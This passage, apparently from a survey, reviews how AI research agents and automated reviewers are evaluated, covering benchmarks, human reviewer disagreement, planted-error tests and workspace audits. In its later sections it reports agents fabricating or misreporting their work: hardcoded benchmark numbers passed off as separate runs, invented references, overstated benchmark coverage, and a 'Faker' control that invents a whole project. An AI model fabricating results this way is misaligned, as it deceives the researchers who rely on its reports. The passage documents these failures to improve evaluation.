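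SciCode, a test of scientific programming that Zhang, Zhou and colleagues discuss, gives a rough idea of how much clustering can matter. It divides 65 problems into 288 smaller ones, about 4.4 each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.0% of the small problems and 4.6% of the whole ones. If its failures had been independent, it would have solved only about 0.3% of the whole problems. Part of the difference arises because some problems have fewer parts. Much of the rest is probably due to clustering, since a model that solves one part of a problem is more likely to solve the next.

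The results from Li and colleagues are less informative on this point. Their agent met 82.1% of all criteria, and tasks had an average of 12.7 criteria each. If failures were independent, it would have met every criterion on about 8% of tasks. It did so on four tasks, or 10%, which is too few to tell whether the failures were independent, although some clearly shared a cause.

Agents can also correct their earlier work. Suppose later checks catch and repair half of System A's failures. Each stage is then sound with probability 0.925, and the chance of a sound project rises from 0.38 to 0.63. A benchmark that scores only the first attempt at each stage would still give System A 0.85. Li and colleagues counted 184 repair steps across their 40 runs, including 25 in one of the four projects that met every criterion.

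Repairing an error depends on noticing it. A crash is hard to miss, but an unfair comparison can run without crashing and produce a neat table. Kong and colleagues warn that early errors can grow as a project continues, particularly when a system keeps generating plausible material without preserving the evidence behind it. In the training-schedule example, the error would grow when the writing stage turned a comparison with unequal training times into a confident claim.

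### Faults that appear only after someone tries the idea

A stage can pass its benchmark test and still be unsound. This is clearest with research ideas, because a proposal can look excellent until someone runs the experiments.

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) followed up the earlier comparison of human and AI ideas by having 43 researchers carry some of them out. Each researcher received a random idea from their preferred topics. Human experts wrote 19 of the ideas, and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated the other 24. Neither the researchers nor the later reviewers knew which were which. The researchers had three months and spent an average of 103 hours on the work. They could change experimental details, such as a dataset or a baseline, but not the core method. Each delivered the code and a paper of at least four pages.

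Then 58 expert reviewers wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects. Si and colleagues compared the scores in these reviews with those that other reviews had given the same ideas before anyone tried them. All four measures run from 1 to 10.

| Measure | Human ideas: before | After | Change | AI ideas: before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 |
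| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures, and the AI ideas went from ahead to behind on each. The human ideas' final lead is less certain, because it is not statistically significant when each idea counts once. The lead is significant on every measure except novelty when each review counts as a separate data point, but several reviews of one project are not independent evidence.

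The reviewers' comments help explain the fall. Those who read the proposals often had to assume that the method would work, and one wrote that an idea would be exciting "if the experiments show significant improvements". Those who read the finished projects had the results, and they also noticed missing baselines, unsuitable measures and high computing costs, which the proposal reviewers had mostly overlooked.

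One AI proposal, on adapting language models to different cultures, shows how a strength at the first stage can become a weakness at the next. The proposal called for native speakers and cultural experts to rate the outputs, which one reviewer praised as a possible major contribution. The researcher who carried it out used an automated judge instead to save time and money. A reviewer of the finished project then objected that, without human ratings, it was hard to tell whether the outputs had really improved. Researchers made this kind of change to six of the AI ideas and none of the human ideas. When Si and colleagues left those six out, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than those of the human ideas.

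Poor execution probably doesn't explain the difference. Reviewers rated the two groups almost equally for faithfulness to the original idea (6.48 for the human ideas and 6.42 for the AI ideas) and equally for code quality. The researchers spent less time on the AI ideas, 94 hours on average compared with 113, which leaves some doubt. Stricter reviewing in the second round may have lowered scores in general, but it can't easily explain why one group's scores fell so much more than the other's.

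The scores before and after execution were only weakly correlated in most cases. For AI ideas, the correlation for excitement was moderately negative, so the proposals that most excited reviewers tended to score lower after execution. The scores from before execution would therefore have been little help in choosing which ideas to fund. The study covers only ideas about prompting, and the AI ideas came from a 2024 model, so the size of the fall may be different for current systems or other kinds of research.

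### Why the idea with the best score disappoints

Most automated systems generate many ideas and pursue the one with the highest predicted score. That idea is likely to be good, but its score is also likely to be too high, because the judge's errors may have helped it win.

Suppose every idea in a batch deserves a 5 out of 10, but the judge's scores vary around 5 with a standard deviation of 1. The top score will average about 6.5 in a batch of ten ideas, 7.5 in a batch of 100 and 8.2 in a batch of 1,000. The ideas in the larger batches are no better, but with more scores, one is more likely to be far too high by chance.

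Ideas do differ in quality, of course. If both their true quality and the judge's errors follow normal distributions, with variances $\sigma_q^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$, an idea that scores $d$ points above the average has an expected true advantage of

$$\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}\,d.$$

When the two variances are equal, an idea that scores 3 points above average is really about 1.5 points better. Choosing it still makes sense, but it is a mistake to expect the full 3 points or to report them as a measure of what the system can do.

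Selection may have contributed to the fall in the AI ideas' scores. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the agent in the study produced 4,000 initial ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. The ranking did not use the human reviewers' scores, so random errors in the ranking could not have inflated those scores. Selection could have inflated them only if the ranking system and the reviewers both rewarded the same misleading features, such as an ambitious plan that nobody could afford. This is plausible, but the study can't show how large the effect was, because all the AI ideas had been through selection.

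The same bias affects results. If the 18% error rate for the new training schedule comes from the best of twenty runs on the same test, part of the improvement is probably luck. A system that picks the best idea, then the best run, then the best draft can add some luck at every step. An evaluator can correct for this by rescoring the final choice with data or judges not used in the selection.

### Ways to combine the scores

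How scores should be combined depends on what the total is for. Starace and colleagues wanted *PaperBench* to measure gradual progress by agents that could not yet reproduce a whole paper, so an incomplete attempt can earn credit for its code even if its results don't match the paper's. They weighted the criteria in its tree by importance rather than difficulty.

Averaging scores up such a tree can let a serious failure barely change the final score. A criterion's share of the final score is the product of its shares of the weight at each level. If it carries a quarter of the weight at each of three levels, its share is $(1/4)^3$, or about 1.6%. Suppose that criterion covers whether the test data stayed separate from the training data. A submission that failed it could still score 98.4%, even though its main result would be worthless.

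*PaperBench* makes some scores depend on earlier work. A submission without the script that runs its experiments gets zero on every criterion about execution or results, however good its code looks. But if the script exists, a fault in an early experiment lowers the score only through the criteria it causes the submission to fail.

*AstaBench* uses a simple average but applies a stricter test to each step. The judge looks for evidence separately in the report, the code and the other files. A step earns credit only if at least one of these shows that the agent did it and none contradicts that. The reports seemed to satisfy 60% of all the criteria, but the code or other files contradicted them on 16% of all the criteria. Checking the other evidence therefore overturned more than a quarter of the successes that a judge would have credited from the reports alone.

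But an invented report can agree with invented code and files, and a judge that only reads them has no direct proof that an experiment took place. Bragg and colleagues included a control called Faker, which has GPT-4.1 invent the report, code and files of a successful project without doing any of the work. Faker scored 39.2% on E2E-Bench, where a simple agent that ran GPT-5 with tools scored 30.0%, although the margins of error overlap. On E2E-Bench-Hard, Faker scored 25.4%. *PaperBench* guards against this kind of fabrication better because it runs the submitted code afresh.

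Faker did not complete a single task, so requiring every step removed the credit for pretending. Its average score also gives a baseline for the other agents. If an agent can get 25.4% on the harder set without doing the work, Asta Panda's 68.2% covers about 57% of the distance from that baseline to a perfect score.

Requiring every step treats a missing minor analysis like a missing experiment and gives nearly all weak systems the same score of zero. It also makes the score more sensitive to the judge's mistakes. Humans checked 50 verdicts by the *AstaBench* judge and found 92% correct. If errors were independent, all the verdicts on a task with 12 criteria would be correct only about 37% of the time. Bragg and colleagues describe cases where the judge was too generous, such as crediting a step that the report mentioned only vaguely, so some of the few projects judged complete may not have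 been.

Meeting every criterion does not guarantee a useful result. In one of the four complete projects from Li and colleagues, the agent tested a new way of recognising emotions in dialogue. Its F1 score, where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.000 to 0.066 depending on the random starting point. The agent reported this openly and met all 12 criteria, which mainly checked whether it had done the required steps. But a method that barely works in any run offers little basis for judging the original hypothesis.

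Some steps that agents miss also matter more than a simple average suggests. Li and colleagues found that the most common gap, affecting 16 of the 40 tasks, was in repeated runs and statistical support. One project scored 86.7%, missing only the criteria for multiple independent runs and an analysis across results. Without these, its main comparison could be indistinguishable from chance.

A gate can deal with such cases without requiring perfection everywhere. For the training schedule, an evaluator might require equal training times and a full account of how many runs the laboratory made, then average the remaining criteria. Gates are difficult to choose in advance, because an evaluator who has not thought of unequal training times will not require equal ones. Reporting the mean, the weakest stage and the share of complete projects together is less elegant, but it would show which kind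 of weakness a system has.

### Finding the stage that failed

A low score for a whole project doesn't show where it went wrong. In *FIRE-Bench*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tried to trace failures to specific stages. Their 30 main tasks come from published studies of how language models behave. An agent receives a research question and the data, but not the original experimental design or conclusions. It has to plan a study, run it and report what it found.

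A language model breaks both the agent's conclusions and the published ones into individual claims and compares them. Precision is the share of the agent's claims that the original findings support, and recall is the share of the original findings that the agent recovered. The F1 score is their harmonic mean. The best agent, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, averaged 46.7 out of 100. Most of the runs date from August 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current agents, but the method of diagnosis is still useful.

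For every wrong or missing claim, another model reads the full trajectory, the original paper and the correct conclusions. It identifies the stage where the error first arose (research planning, implementation, execution or drawing conclusions), picks one of 16 error types and cites evidence from the trajectory. The researchers then review each verdict and settle unclear cases by discussion. They attributed most errors to planning and drawing conclusions, and relatively few to writing or running the code.

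One task shows how a planning error can go undetected in later stages. The original study tested whether a model's medical predictions depended on a patient's race. It removed all racial indicators from clinical notes, added back a single label and compared the predictions for otherwise identical notes. The agents added labels to notes that still contained other clues to the patient's background, so their programs could run correctly and still fail to isolate the effect of the label. Two agents scored zero, and none scored above 34.2.

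The evidence for this diagnosis is weaker than the evidence for the scores. Wang and colleagues had people check the automatic comparison of claims on a third of the reference cases and found good agreement (an F1 of 0.89), but that check did not cover the assignment of errors to stages. Human review of each verdict is a safeguard, but reviewers who first see a model's answer and its supporting evidence may accept a verdict they would not have reached themselves. Having two people label the same failures without seeing the model's verdict would be a stronger test.

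Recording only the first error also makes later stages look better than they are. If a flawed plan leads to a wrong claim, a bug in the code behind the same claim may never be counted. The main source of failure can also change with the task. On ten further tasks from computer vision and the study of neural networks, Wang and colleagues found that the more demanding computations shifted it from planning to implementation and execution.

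Even if a label correctly identifies the stage at fault, fixing that stage might not have saved the project. An experiment can test this more directly by replacing one stage with a version known to be good and letting the agent do the rest. In a simple example from SciCode, giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet the scientific background raised the share of whole problems it solved from 4.6% to 12.3%. Missing knowledge was therefore one cause of failure, but the model still failed to solve most of the problems when given the background.

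## How far human and automated judges can be trusted

Only some research outputs have a right answer that a program can check. Ideas, papers and whole projects usually need a judge, and their scores are only as reliable as that judge. Developers tend to defend an automated judge by showing that it agrees with people, but people often disagree with each other.

### How often human reviewers disagree

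The machine-learning conference NeurIPS has twice sent some of its submissions to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) reports that in 2014 the committees disagreed on whether to accept 43 of 166 papers, or about 26%. The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, and the committees disagreed on 23.0% of them, according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%.

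The 23% disagreement rate looks low because both committees rejected most papers. The percentages imply that the committees both rejected about 580 papers, both accepted about 99 and split on about 203. If they had accepted the same share of papers at random, they would have split on about 35%, so review removed only about a third of the disagreement expected by chance.

About half of the variation in reviewers' quality scores in the 2014 data was subjective. Among accepted papers, the scores did not correlate with later citations, although accepted papers vary less in quality than all submissions, which would weaken any correlation. But some of the splits in 2021 arose because one committee found a flaw that the other had missed. If neither had found it, the committees would have agreed and the decision would have been worse, so a high rate of agreement doesn't show that reviewers are right.

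### What an acceptance shows

Acceptance by a conference is therefore weak evidence about any single paper, and weaker still when nobody knows how many papers a team submitted. Lu and colleagues calculate that in the 2021 experiment, one committee accepted about 17% of the papers that the other rejected. A team that submits ten such papers, each with an independent 17% chance of acceptance, has an 84% chance of getting at least one accepted. If the team announces only its successes, its system will appear to write papers of conference standard.

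Outsiders can rarely check for this. Lu and colleagues note that ICLR is the only major machine-learning conference that releases all its decisions, and even its record wouldn't show which rejected papers came from a particular AI system. Their own report on The AI Scientist gives the number of submissions (three), names the only venue and describes how people selected the papers, which makes it more informative than most announcements could be. Without these details, readers can't work out an acceptance rate.

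Some reviews presented as human are also written by AI. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Pangram that classed 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews as fully AI-generated, which the conference's rules forbid. Acceptance at ICLR may therefore already depend partly on automated judgment.

### How automated reviewers work

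The AI Scientist's reviewer runs on o4-mini, a small OpenAI model. It reads a paper's PDF and the NeurIPS reviewer guidelines, then writes five separate reviews. Each lists strengths and weaknesses and scores the paper for soundness, presentation, contribution and overall quality. The model then acts as an area chair, the senior reviewer who weighs the others' opinions, and decides whether to accept the paper.

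Lu and colleagues compared these decisions with ICLR's real ones. The model's training data might have included decisions on older papers, so they tested 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024 separately from papers from 2025, after the model's knowledge cutoff. Their human baseline was the agreement between the two NeurIPS committees of 2021.

| Judge | Balanced accuracy | F1 score | Rejected papers it would accept | Accepted papers it would reject |
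|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human committee | 0.66 | 0.49 | 17% | 52% |
| Automated reviewer, 2017–2024 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 45% | 17% |
| Automated reviewer, 2025 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 52% | 17% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on accepted papers and its accuracy on rejected ones. By this measure the automated reviewer matches the human committees, and its score drops only slightly after the cutoff, which suggests that memorised decisions helped it only a little. But the human committees' main error was rejecting about half of the papers that their counterparts accepted, while the automated reviewer's was accepting about half of the papers that ICLR had rejected. ICLR accepted 44% of the 2025 sample, whereas the automated reviewer would have accepted about 66%. Of the papers the reviewer would have accepted, ICLR had rejected about 44%.

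The F1 scores for the automated reviewer and for people aren't comparable, so the automated reviewer's higher score doesn't show that it is better. F1 combines the share of a judge's acceptances that were correct with the share of acceptable papers that the judge accepted, so it rises when more of the sample is acceptable. A reviewer that accepted every paper in the 2025 sample would get an F1 of about 0.61, above the human score of 0.49. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the papers came from different conferences and that the comparison is inexact.

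They also used the reviewer to show that The AI Scientist's papers improve with newer models and more compute. Leniency alone doesn't undermine that trend, since the same reviewer graded all the papers. But it does cast doubt on their claim that the average paper is now close to workshop standard, because a lenient reviewer makes papers seem closer to that standard than they are.

The Stanford Agentic Reviewer gathers more background before it judges a paper. Jiang and Ng explain in *Tech Overview* that it converts the paper to text, searches for work on the same problem, benchmarks and techniques, and summarises the most relevant papers. It then writes a review and rates the paper on seven qualities, including originality, clarity, the soundness of the experiments and whether the claims have enough support. A linear regression that Jiang and Ng fitted to human scores for 150 ICLR 2025 submissions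 combines the seven ratings into one score.

On 147 other submissions, the Spearman correlation between this number and one human reviewer's score was 0.42, compared with 0.41 between two human reviewers. The system was worse than a single human score at predicting acceptance. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, it scored the accepted one higher about 75% of the time, compared with 84% for the human score. Jiang and Ng point out that the human scores had an advantage because the conference used them to make the decisions.

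### Why agreement on scores is not enough

A judge whose scores reach a correlation of 0.42 with a person's agrees with that person about as poorly as another person does. The two correlations can also have different causes. The Stanford system learns to predict the score a typical reviewer would give, because its regression is fitted to human scores. A human reviewer may depart from the typical score on a whim or because they noticed a flaw that nobody else did, as in some of the NeurIPS splits, and one can't tell which from the correlation.

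Decisive flaws are probably also too rare for missing them to lower a judge's correlation much. Suppose 5% of papers have a fatal flaw that ought to lower their score by three standard deviations. A judge that assessed everything else perfectly but missed every one of these flaws would still have a correlation of about 0.84 with the correct scores, twice the correlation between the human reviewers.

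The human scores may reflect the same blind spot. For example, the reprinted reviews of The AI Scientist's best paper don't mention the overlap between its training and test data. An automated judge that predicted the reviewers' scores exactly would have been just as wrong about the paper.

### Tests with known errors

A more direct test is to give the judge papers that contain a known error. For *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) made such papers from ones accepted at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They had GPT 5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro list each paper's main claims, then alter the text so that one claim no longer held. People who checked a sample judged 97% of GPT 5's errors and 90% of Gemini's to be genuine scientific errors.

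Five models then read the resulting 713 papers and listed up to ten suspicious passages for each paper, with the most serious first. GPT 5 did best. Its full lists included part of the planted error in 39.1% of the papers, and its top three passages did so in 19.2%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst, with full lists that included part of the error in 19.8% of the papers.

The planted errors were harder to find than average, because Xi and colleagues had each model look for the errors it had planted and discarded the ones it found. GPT 5 found 726 (53%) of its 1,358 errors that reached this step, and Gemini found 47% of its own. The 39.1% is therefore a poor estimate of how many ordinary errors GPT 5 would catch. The score also doesn't count false alarms. Every paper in the test had a planted error, so the results don't measure how often a model would flag a sound paper.

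*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) used real errors instead. Its benchmark, SPOT, has 91 errors from 83 papers across a range of sciences. The original authors had acknowledged every error, retracting their papers over 32 and publishing corrections for the other 59. OpenAI's o3, the best of ten models from early 2025, found 21.1% of the errors in a typical run. Only 6.1% of the problems it reported matched a known error, which is about 15 unmatched reports for every match. Some of the unmatched reports could have been real errors that nobody had recorded, but Son and colleagues thought this unlikely after experts had studied examples.

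o3 had the better overall score, but that score doesn't show how much each model's results varied by type of error. With four attempts at each paper, o3 found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated figures. GPT-4.1 found 44.4% of the duplicated figures but fewer than 5% of the errors in equations and proofs.

In both of these tests, the models knew that they were looking for errors. Most automated reviewers have to write a general review instead. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) tested whether bad logic changes what these reviewers write. They used a language model to break the link between the results and the conclusions in 133 accepted papers. One edit lowered a score in a table from 0.907 to 0.807, another added a claim of a 7% improvement that no experiment had produced, and others presented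 a correlation as a cause. For comparison, they made harmless changes to the same papers, such as switching between British and American spelling.

If a reviewer notices that a paper's logic is broken, its review should comment more on soundness, contain fewer positive remarks and give a lower score. Dycke and Gurevych tested 12 automatic reviewers, including some that used GPT-4.1 and others trained on human reviews. None reacted significantly more to broken logic than to harmless changes to a paper on any of the three measures.

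Dycke and Gurevych's method could detect a reaction to a planted flaw. They included an artificial reviewer that always mentioned the flaw and lowered its score, and its reviews differed significantly on all three measures. The test might still have missed a reviewer that noticed only a few of the flaws, because it measures average effects. Some of the edits were also debatable. Human checkers thought 90% of a sample of the edits damaged the paper's soundness, but they often disagreed about which ones did.

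How the judge is prompted may explain part of the failure. Xi and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Liu and Shah gave GPT-4 13 papers containing deliberate errors. It struggled to find the errors when asked to review the papers, but did better when asked to look for errors. A general review also has to cover novelty, clarity and much else, so a judge meant to catch faulty reasoning probably needs that as its only task.

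### Results for newer models

Models have become much better at finding mathematical errors. Jayaram and colleagues tested Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) on 29 errors from SPOT, all in equations or proofs from mathematics and computer science. Gemini 3.1 Pro alone found 16 of them (55.2%). PAT, which runs on the same model, found 26 (89.7%).

PAT divides a paper into sections by theme and uses more compute on the harder ones. Separate agents check each section with the full paper as context. A final agent then merges their reports and searches the web to remove fabrications such as nonexistent theorems. In one case, Gemini accepted a false statement about a type of function between mathematical spaces, but PAT constructed a counterexample, which showed that the paper's main theorem had no valid proof.

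The progress since 2025 is smaller than it first appears. Jayaram and colleagues compare their results with the original 21.1%, but that score covers every type of error, including the duplicated figures that o3 always missed. With four attempts, o3 had already found 62.6% of errors in equations and proofs, even though the original grader was stricter about wording. The retractions and corrections are also public, so some may have been in a newer model's training data. PAT's lead over plain Gemini is more convincing, because the same grader marked both on the same papers.

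The results also leave out false alarms, which were the larger problem for o3. The closest evidence comes from surveys of authors who used PAT before submitting to two conferences in 2025 and 2026. At ICML, 64.8% of 733 respondents said its feedback was mostly or entirely factual. At STOC, a conference on theoretical computer science, 55.8% of 124 said so. PAT sometimes misunderstood a correct proof and declared it wrong. Authors can dismiss such a mistake when PAT checks their own paper, but it would do more harm if PAT decided which papers to accept.

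### Judging which research is worth doing

Unlike the validity of a proof, the merit of a research proposal is a matter of opinion. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models share the opinions of experienced AI safety researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

At first the researchers agreed on an estimated 53% of comparisons, barely better than chance. After they discussed the proposals and dropped the scores they weren't confident about, this estimate rose to 68%. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the label on 77% of the remaining 92 pairs, which are the clearest cases.

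The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels on 60% of the pairs. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so Fable 5 may have done no better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near 50%, although both were among the best on general tests of agents. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with people, since Fable 5 already reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. When the proposals answered the same question, models may have given too much weight to how closely each one addressed it.

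Agreement with the expert labels in TASTE is also only a proxy for good judgment, because nobody carried out the proposals. In the earlier study, where researchers did carry out the ideas, expert scores from before the experiments poorly predicted the scores afterwards, so a model that disagrees with the experts on some pairs in TASTE could be right.

If the judge that guides a system's revisions also gives the final score, the system can gain points by learning what that judge likes. Kong and colleagues describe ARIS, a system that worked overnight on a draft, ran more than 20 experiments, removed unsupported claims and raised the draft's review score from 5.0 to 7.5. Some of that gain may be real improvement. A new judge, or a person who hasn't seen the earlier drafts, would measure that improvement better.

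### Validating a judge for each property

A judge can be good at one kind of assessment and useless at another, so it has to be tested on the property it will score. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues give the example of SurGE, a benchmark for survey articles. Its developers compared its scores for structure and content with expert rankings, but that comparison is not evidence that its separate citation scores are accurate. A judge of citations has to be tested separately, on citations that people have already checked.

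Hwang and colleagues (2026), cited by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, studied long answers to scientific questions and found that an automated judge can agree well with experts about which systems are better but less well about individual answers. Suppose experts give one system's answers an average of 7 and another's an average of 6, with some good and some bad answers from each. A judge that recognised each system's style and gave every answer from the first a 7 and every answer from the second a 6 would rank the systems correctly, but it couldn't distinguish a good answer from a bad one by the same system.

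Such a judge might be adequate for a leaderboard, at least until a new system with a different style arrived. It would not help decide which of an agent's 100 papers are worth reading, or whether a particular paper is sound.

For the project on training schedules, the evaluator needs a judge that can recognise an unfair comparison. The evaluator can test a judge by collecting projects with fair comparisons and making a copy of each in which one group of models trains for longer. A good judge would object to the altered copies and accept the originals. Testing on the originals matters because false alarms can outnumber correct objections when most projects are sound. Suppose 10% of projects have an unfair comparison, and the judge catches 80% of those but also objects to 20% of the fair ones. Only about 31% of its objections would be correct.

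### What automated judges do better

The strongest reason to use automated judges is the amount of work to be judged. Jayaram and colleagues report that submissions to ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS rose from 17,051 in 2020 to 45,354 in 2025, and estimate 73,883 for 2026. PAT reviewed more than 4,700 papers for authors at the two conferences. In the ICML survey, 35.4% of authors said PAT had found a problem in their theory that took over an hour to fix, and 31% said they had run new experiments because of its comments. The authors who answered may have been more satisfied than those who didn't, but even a much lower rate would mean many corrected papers.

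An automated judge can also help human reviewers instead of replacing them. At ICLR 2025, the organisers had an AI system comment on 18,946 randomly chosen reviews and let the reviewers decide whether to change anything. ICLR's *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality* (2025) reports that 26.6% of the reviewers who received feedback updated their reviews. A bad suggestion does little damage if the reviewer recognises and ignores it.

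Consistency is a less certain advantage. An evaluator can give the same instructions to the same model for every paper, which a conference with thousands of reviewers cannot do. Yet Dycke and Gurevych found that even harmless edits, such as changes of spelling, altered much of what the automatic reviewers wrote. Depending on the reviewer, only 27% to 57% of the distinct points in a pair of reviews appeared in both. An evaluator can measure this variation by running the judge again and reduce it by averaging several reviews, as The AI Scientist's reviewer does. Averaging doesn't correct a bias that all the reviews share, such as leniency.

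Automated judges can also examine far more evidence than a conference reviewer, who usually sees only the paper. In *FIRE-Bench*, a model read the full trajectory of each run to find where an error began, which would take a person hours for a long run. A judge given the code and data behind The AI Scientist's paper could have found the overlap by comparing the two sets of examples.

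## Checking the paper against the code and logs

A reviewer needs the workspace as well as the manuscript to check a paper's account of its experiments. The AstaBench judge had both, and it found reports that the code or other files contradicted. Several studies in 2026 checked whole papers this way, and their estimates of how often automated papers misreport their own work differ widely.

### How the check works

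The reviewer needs everything the agent left behind, including the plan, code, settings, logs and result files. Access should be read-only, because a reviewer that is itself an agent could otherwise change the files it is checking. It then makes four comparisons:

1. It compares the numbers in the paper with the result files, and looks in the logs for signs that the runs took place.
2. It reads the code to see whether it implements the method in the paper, with the settings that the paper gives.
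3. It compares the plan with the finished runs to find baselines or ablations that the agent never ran.
4. It searches scholarly databases for every reference and checks the title, authors and venue.

For the training-schedule project, a reviewer would find the 18% error rate in the results file and see from the logs that it came from the best of twenty runs. The reviewer would also see in the code that one group of models trained for longer, but would still have to recognise the longer training as a fault, since the paper might describe it accurately.

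### ResearchArena

In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of review to 117 papers. Their set-up, ResearchArena, gives an ordinary coding agent a topic and short guidelines, and lets it carry out the project with very little scaffolding. They tested Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.4 and Kimi Code with Kimi K2.5. Each agent made three attempts at each of 13 computer science topics, such as compiler optimisation, privacy and computer vision. In each attempt, the agent proposed an idea, planned and ran experiments, wrote a paper and revised its work along the way. The guidelines required every number to match the agent's results and prohibited making any up.

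Each paper then went through three kinds of review. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer scored only the manuscript. Claude Code, Codex and Kimi Code each reviewed the paper with read-only access to the workspace, which produced 351 reviews. On their checklist, invented references, missing code or numbers that contradict the result files are grounds for automatic rejection. Finally, two of the study's authors jointly inspected the manuscript, the workspace and the earlier reviews.

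| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, manuscript only | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Average score, with workspace | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Papers whose results or settings differ from the workspace | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Papers with invented or incorrect references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Papers with underpowered experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Papers that depart from the plan | 18% | 21% | 33% |

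The manuscript-only scores look encouraging. The same reviewer scored 200 human papers submitted to ICLR 2025, averaging 5.59 for accepted papers and 5.34 for rejected ones, and Claude Code's papers fell between the two. Across all three agents, a paper cost about $9 on average.

However, the automated reviewer's scores for accepted and rejected papers differed by only 0.25 points, while human reviewers' scores for the same papers differed by 1.52. The human scores again had the advantage of having decided the outcome, but 0.25 is also small compared with the spread of the automated scores. If the scores in each group follow a normal distribution, the automated reviewer would rank a random accepted paper above a random rejected one only about 60% of the time. Jiang and Ng reported about 75% in their own test. An average of 5.45 is therefore weak evidence that Claude Code's papers are as good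 as human ones.

The reviewer's written comments were less favourable than its scores. Zhang, Wang and colleagues read every review and classed its recommendation as accept or reject. By that measure, the reviewer would have accepted 76% of the accepted human papers, 52% of the rejected ones and 41% of Claude Code's papers.

### What access to the workspace changed

All three agents scored lower when the reviewers could see the workspace, but access may not be the only reason. Different reviewers produced the two sets of scores, and some agents reviewed much more harshly than others. Across all the papers, Codex gave an average score of 2.9, Claude Code 4.0 and Kimi Code 5.7. With Kimi Code as the only reviewer, every agent's average would have been higher than its manuscript-only score. No human papers went through the workspace review, so it is unknown how far their scores would have fallen.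 To isolate the effect of access, the same reviewers would have to score the same papers with and without the workspace.

Of Kimi Code's 39 papers, a paper about privacy in compressed models had the highest manuscript-only score (5.30). All three agents gave it 0 when they had access to the workspace, a score that the guidelines reserve for trivial, wrong or fabricated work.

The authors' own inspection is stronger evidence than these scores because the authors recorded specific faults that others can check. In one Kimi Code paper, on adapting vision models to new data, the benchmark results were constants written into the code. The program added random variation to them and saved the output as if it came from separate runs. The reviewer had to read the code to find this, because the paper and the result files contained the same invented numbers.

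Claude Code's misreporting was usually less extreme. One of its papers, on the order of compiler optimisations, claimed to cover 87 benchmark programs, but the workspace contained evidence for only 20. Agents that reviewed this paper with access to the workspace still gave it an average score of 5.33, well above the 4.60 average for Claude Code's papers. Access lets reviewers find such faults but doesn't guarantee that they will.

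A newer auditor did much better on claims known to be corrupted. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) extracted 50 claims from its own system's research output and asked an audit agent to use the system's provenance records to find the incorrect ones. GPT-5.6-Sol, as the auditor, achieved an F1 score of 0.965. The test covers only one dataset and unusually well-organised records.

The reference figures in the table count both citations to papers that don't exist and citations to real papers with wrong authors or other details. Getting a venue wrong is much less serious than inventing a paper.

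### Honest papers with too little evidence

Codex rarely misreported anything, but 41% of its papers had underpowered experiments, meaning too few datasets, models or repeated runs to support a conclusion. It planned an average of 5.7 experiments per project, compared with 10.6 for Claude Code and 13.2 for Kimi Code. One Codex paper tested a method for classifying damaged images using only one model and one small family of images. Such a paper can match its workspace and still establish very little. Kimi Code planned the most experiments but spent the least time on its projects, about four hours each, compared with seven for Codex and thirteen for Claude Code.

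Some omissions can't be detected from the workspace. A Claude Code paper on data-cleaning pipelines closely resembled an earlier method called ShapleyPipe but didn't cite it or compare against it. A reviewer could find this only by knowing or searching the literature.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested whether faster hardware would help by having Codex repeat the eight topics that need graphics processors on Nvidia H100s instead of the older A6000. Its average score with the workspace fell from 4.50 to 4.26. The score rose on three topics, stayed the same on one and fell on four. They conclude that the bottleneck was the design of the experiments, not computing power. That is plausible for Codex, which planned small studies, but the rerun did not include Claude Code or Kimi Code, whose larger plans might have benefited more.

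The authors judged that none of the 117 papers met the standard of a leading conference. The study covers only computer science and models from early 2026. The inspectors saw the automated reviews before inspecting the papers, and they worked jointly, so the study doesn't measure how often independent inspectors would agree.

Newer models appear more reliable, though the comparison is inexact because the test was different. *Into the Unknown* (2026) gave nine agents research problems based on 15 papers and checked the integrity of each submission against a rubric. GPT-6 Astra passed every integrity criterion on 11 of the 15, GPT-5.6-Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents failed at least one criterion on all 15. This standard is strict, since Astra fell short on four of the 15 despite meeting 97.8% of the individual criteria.

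### Why agents invent data

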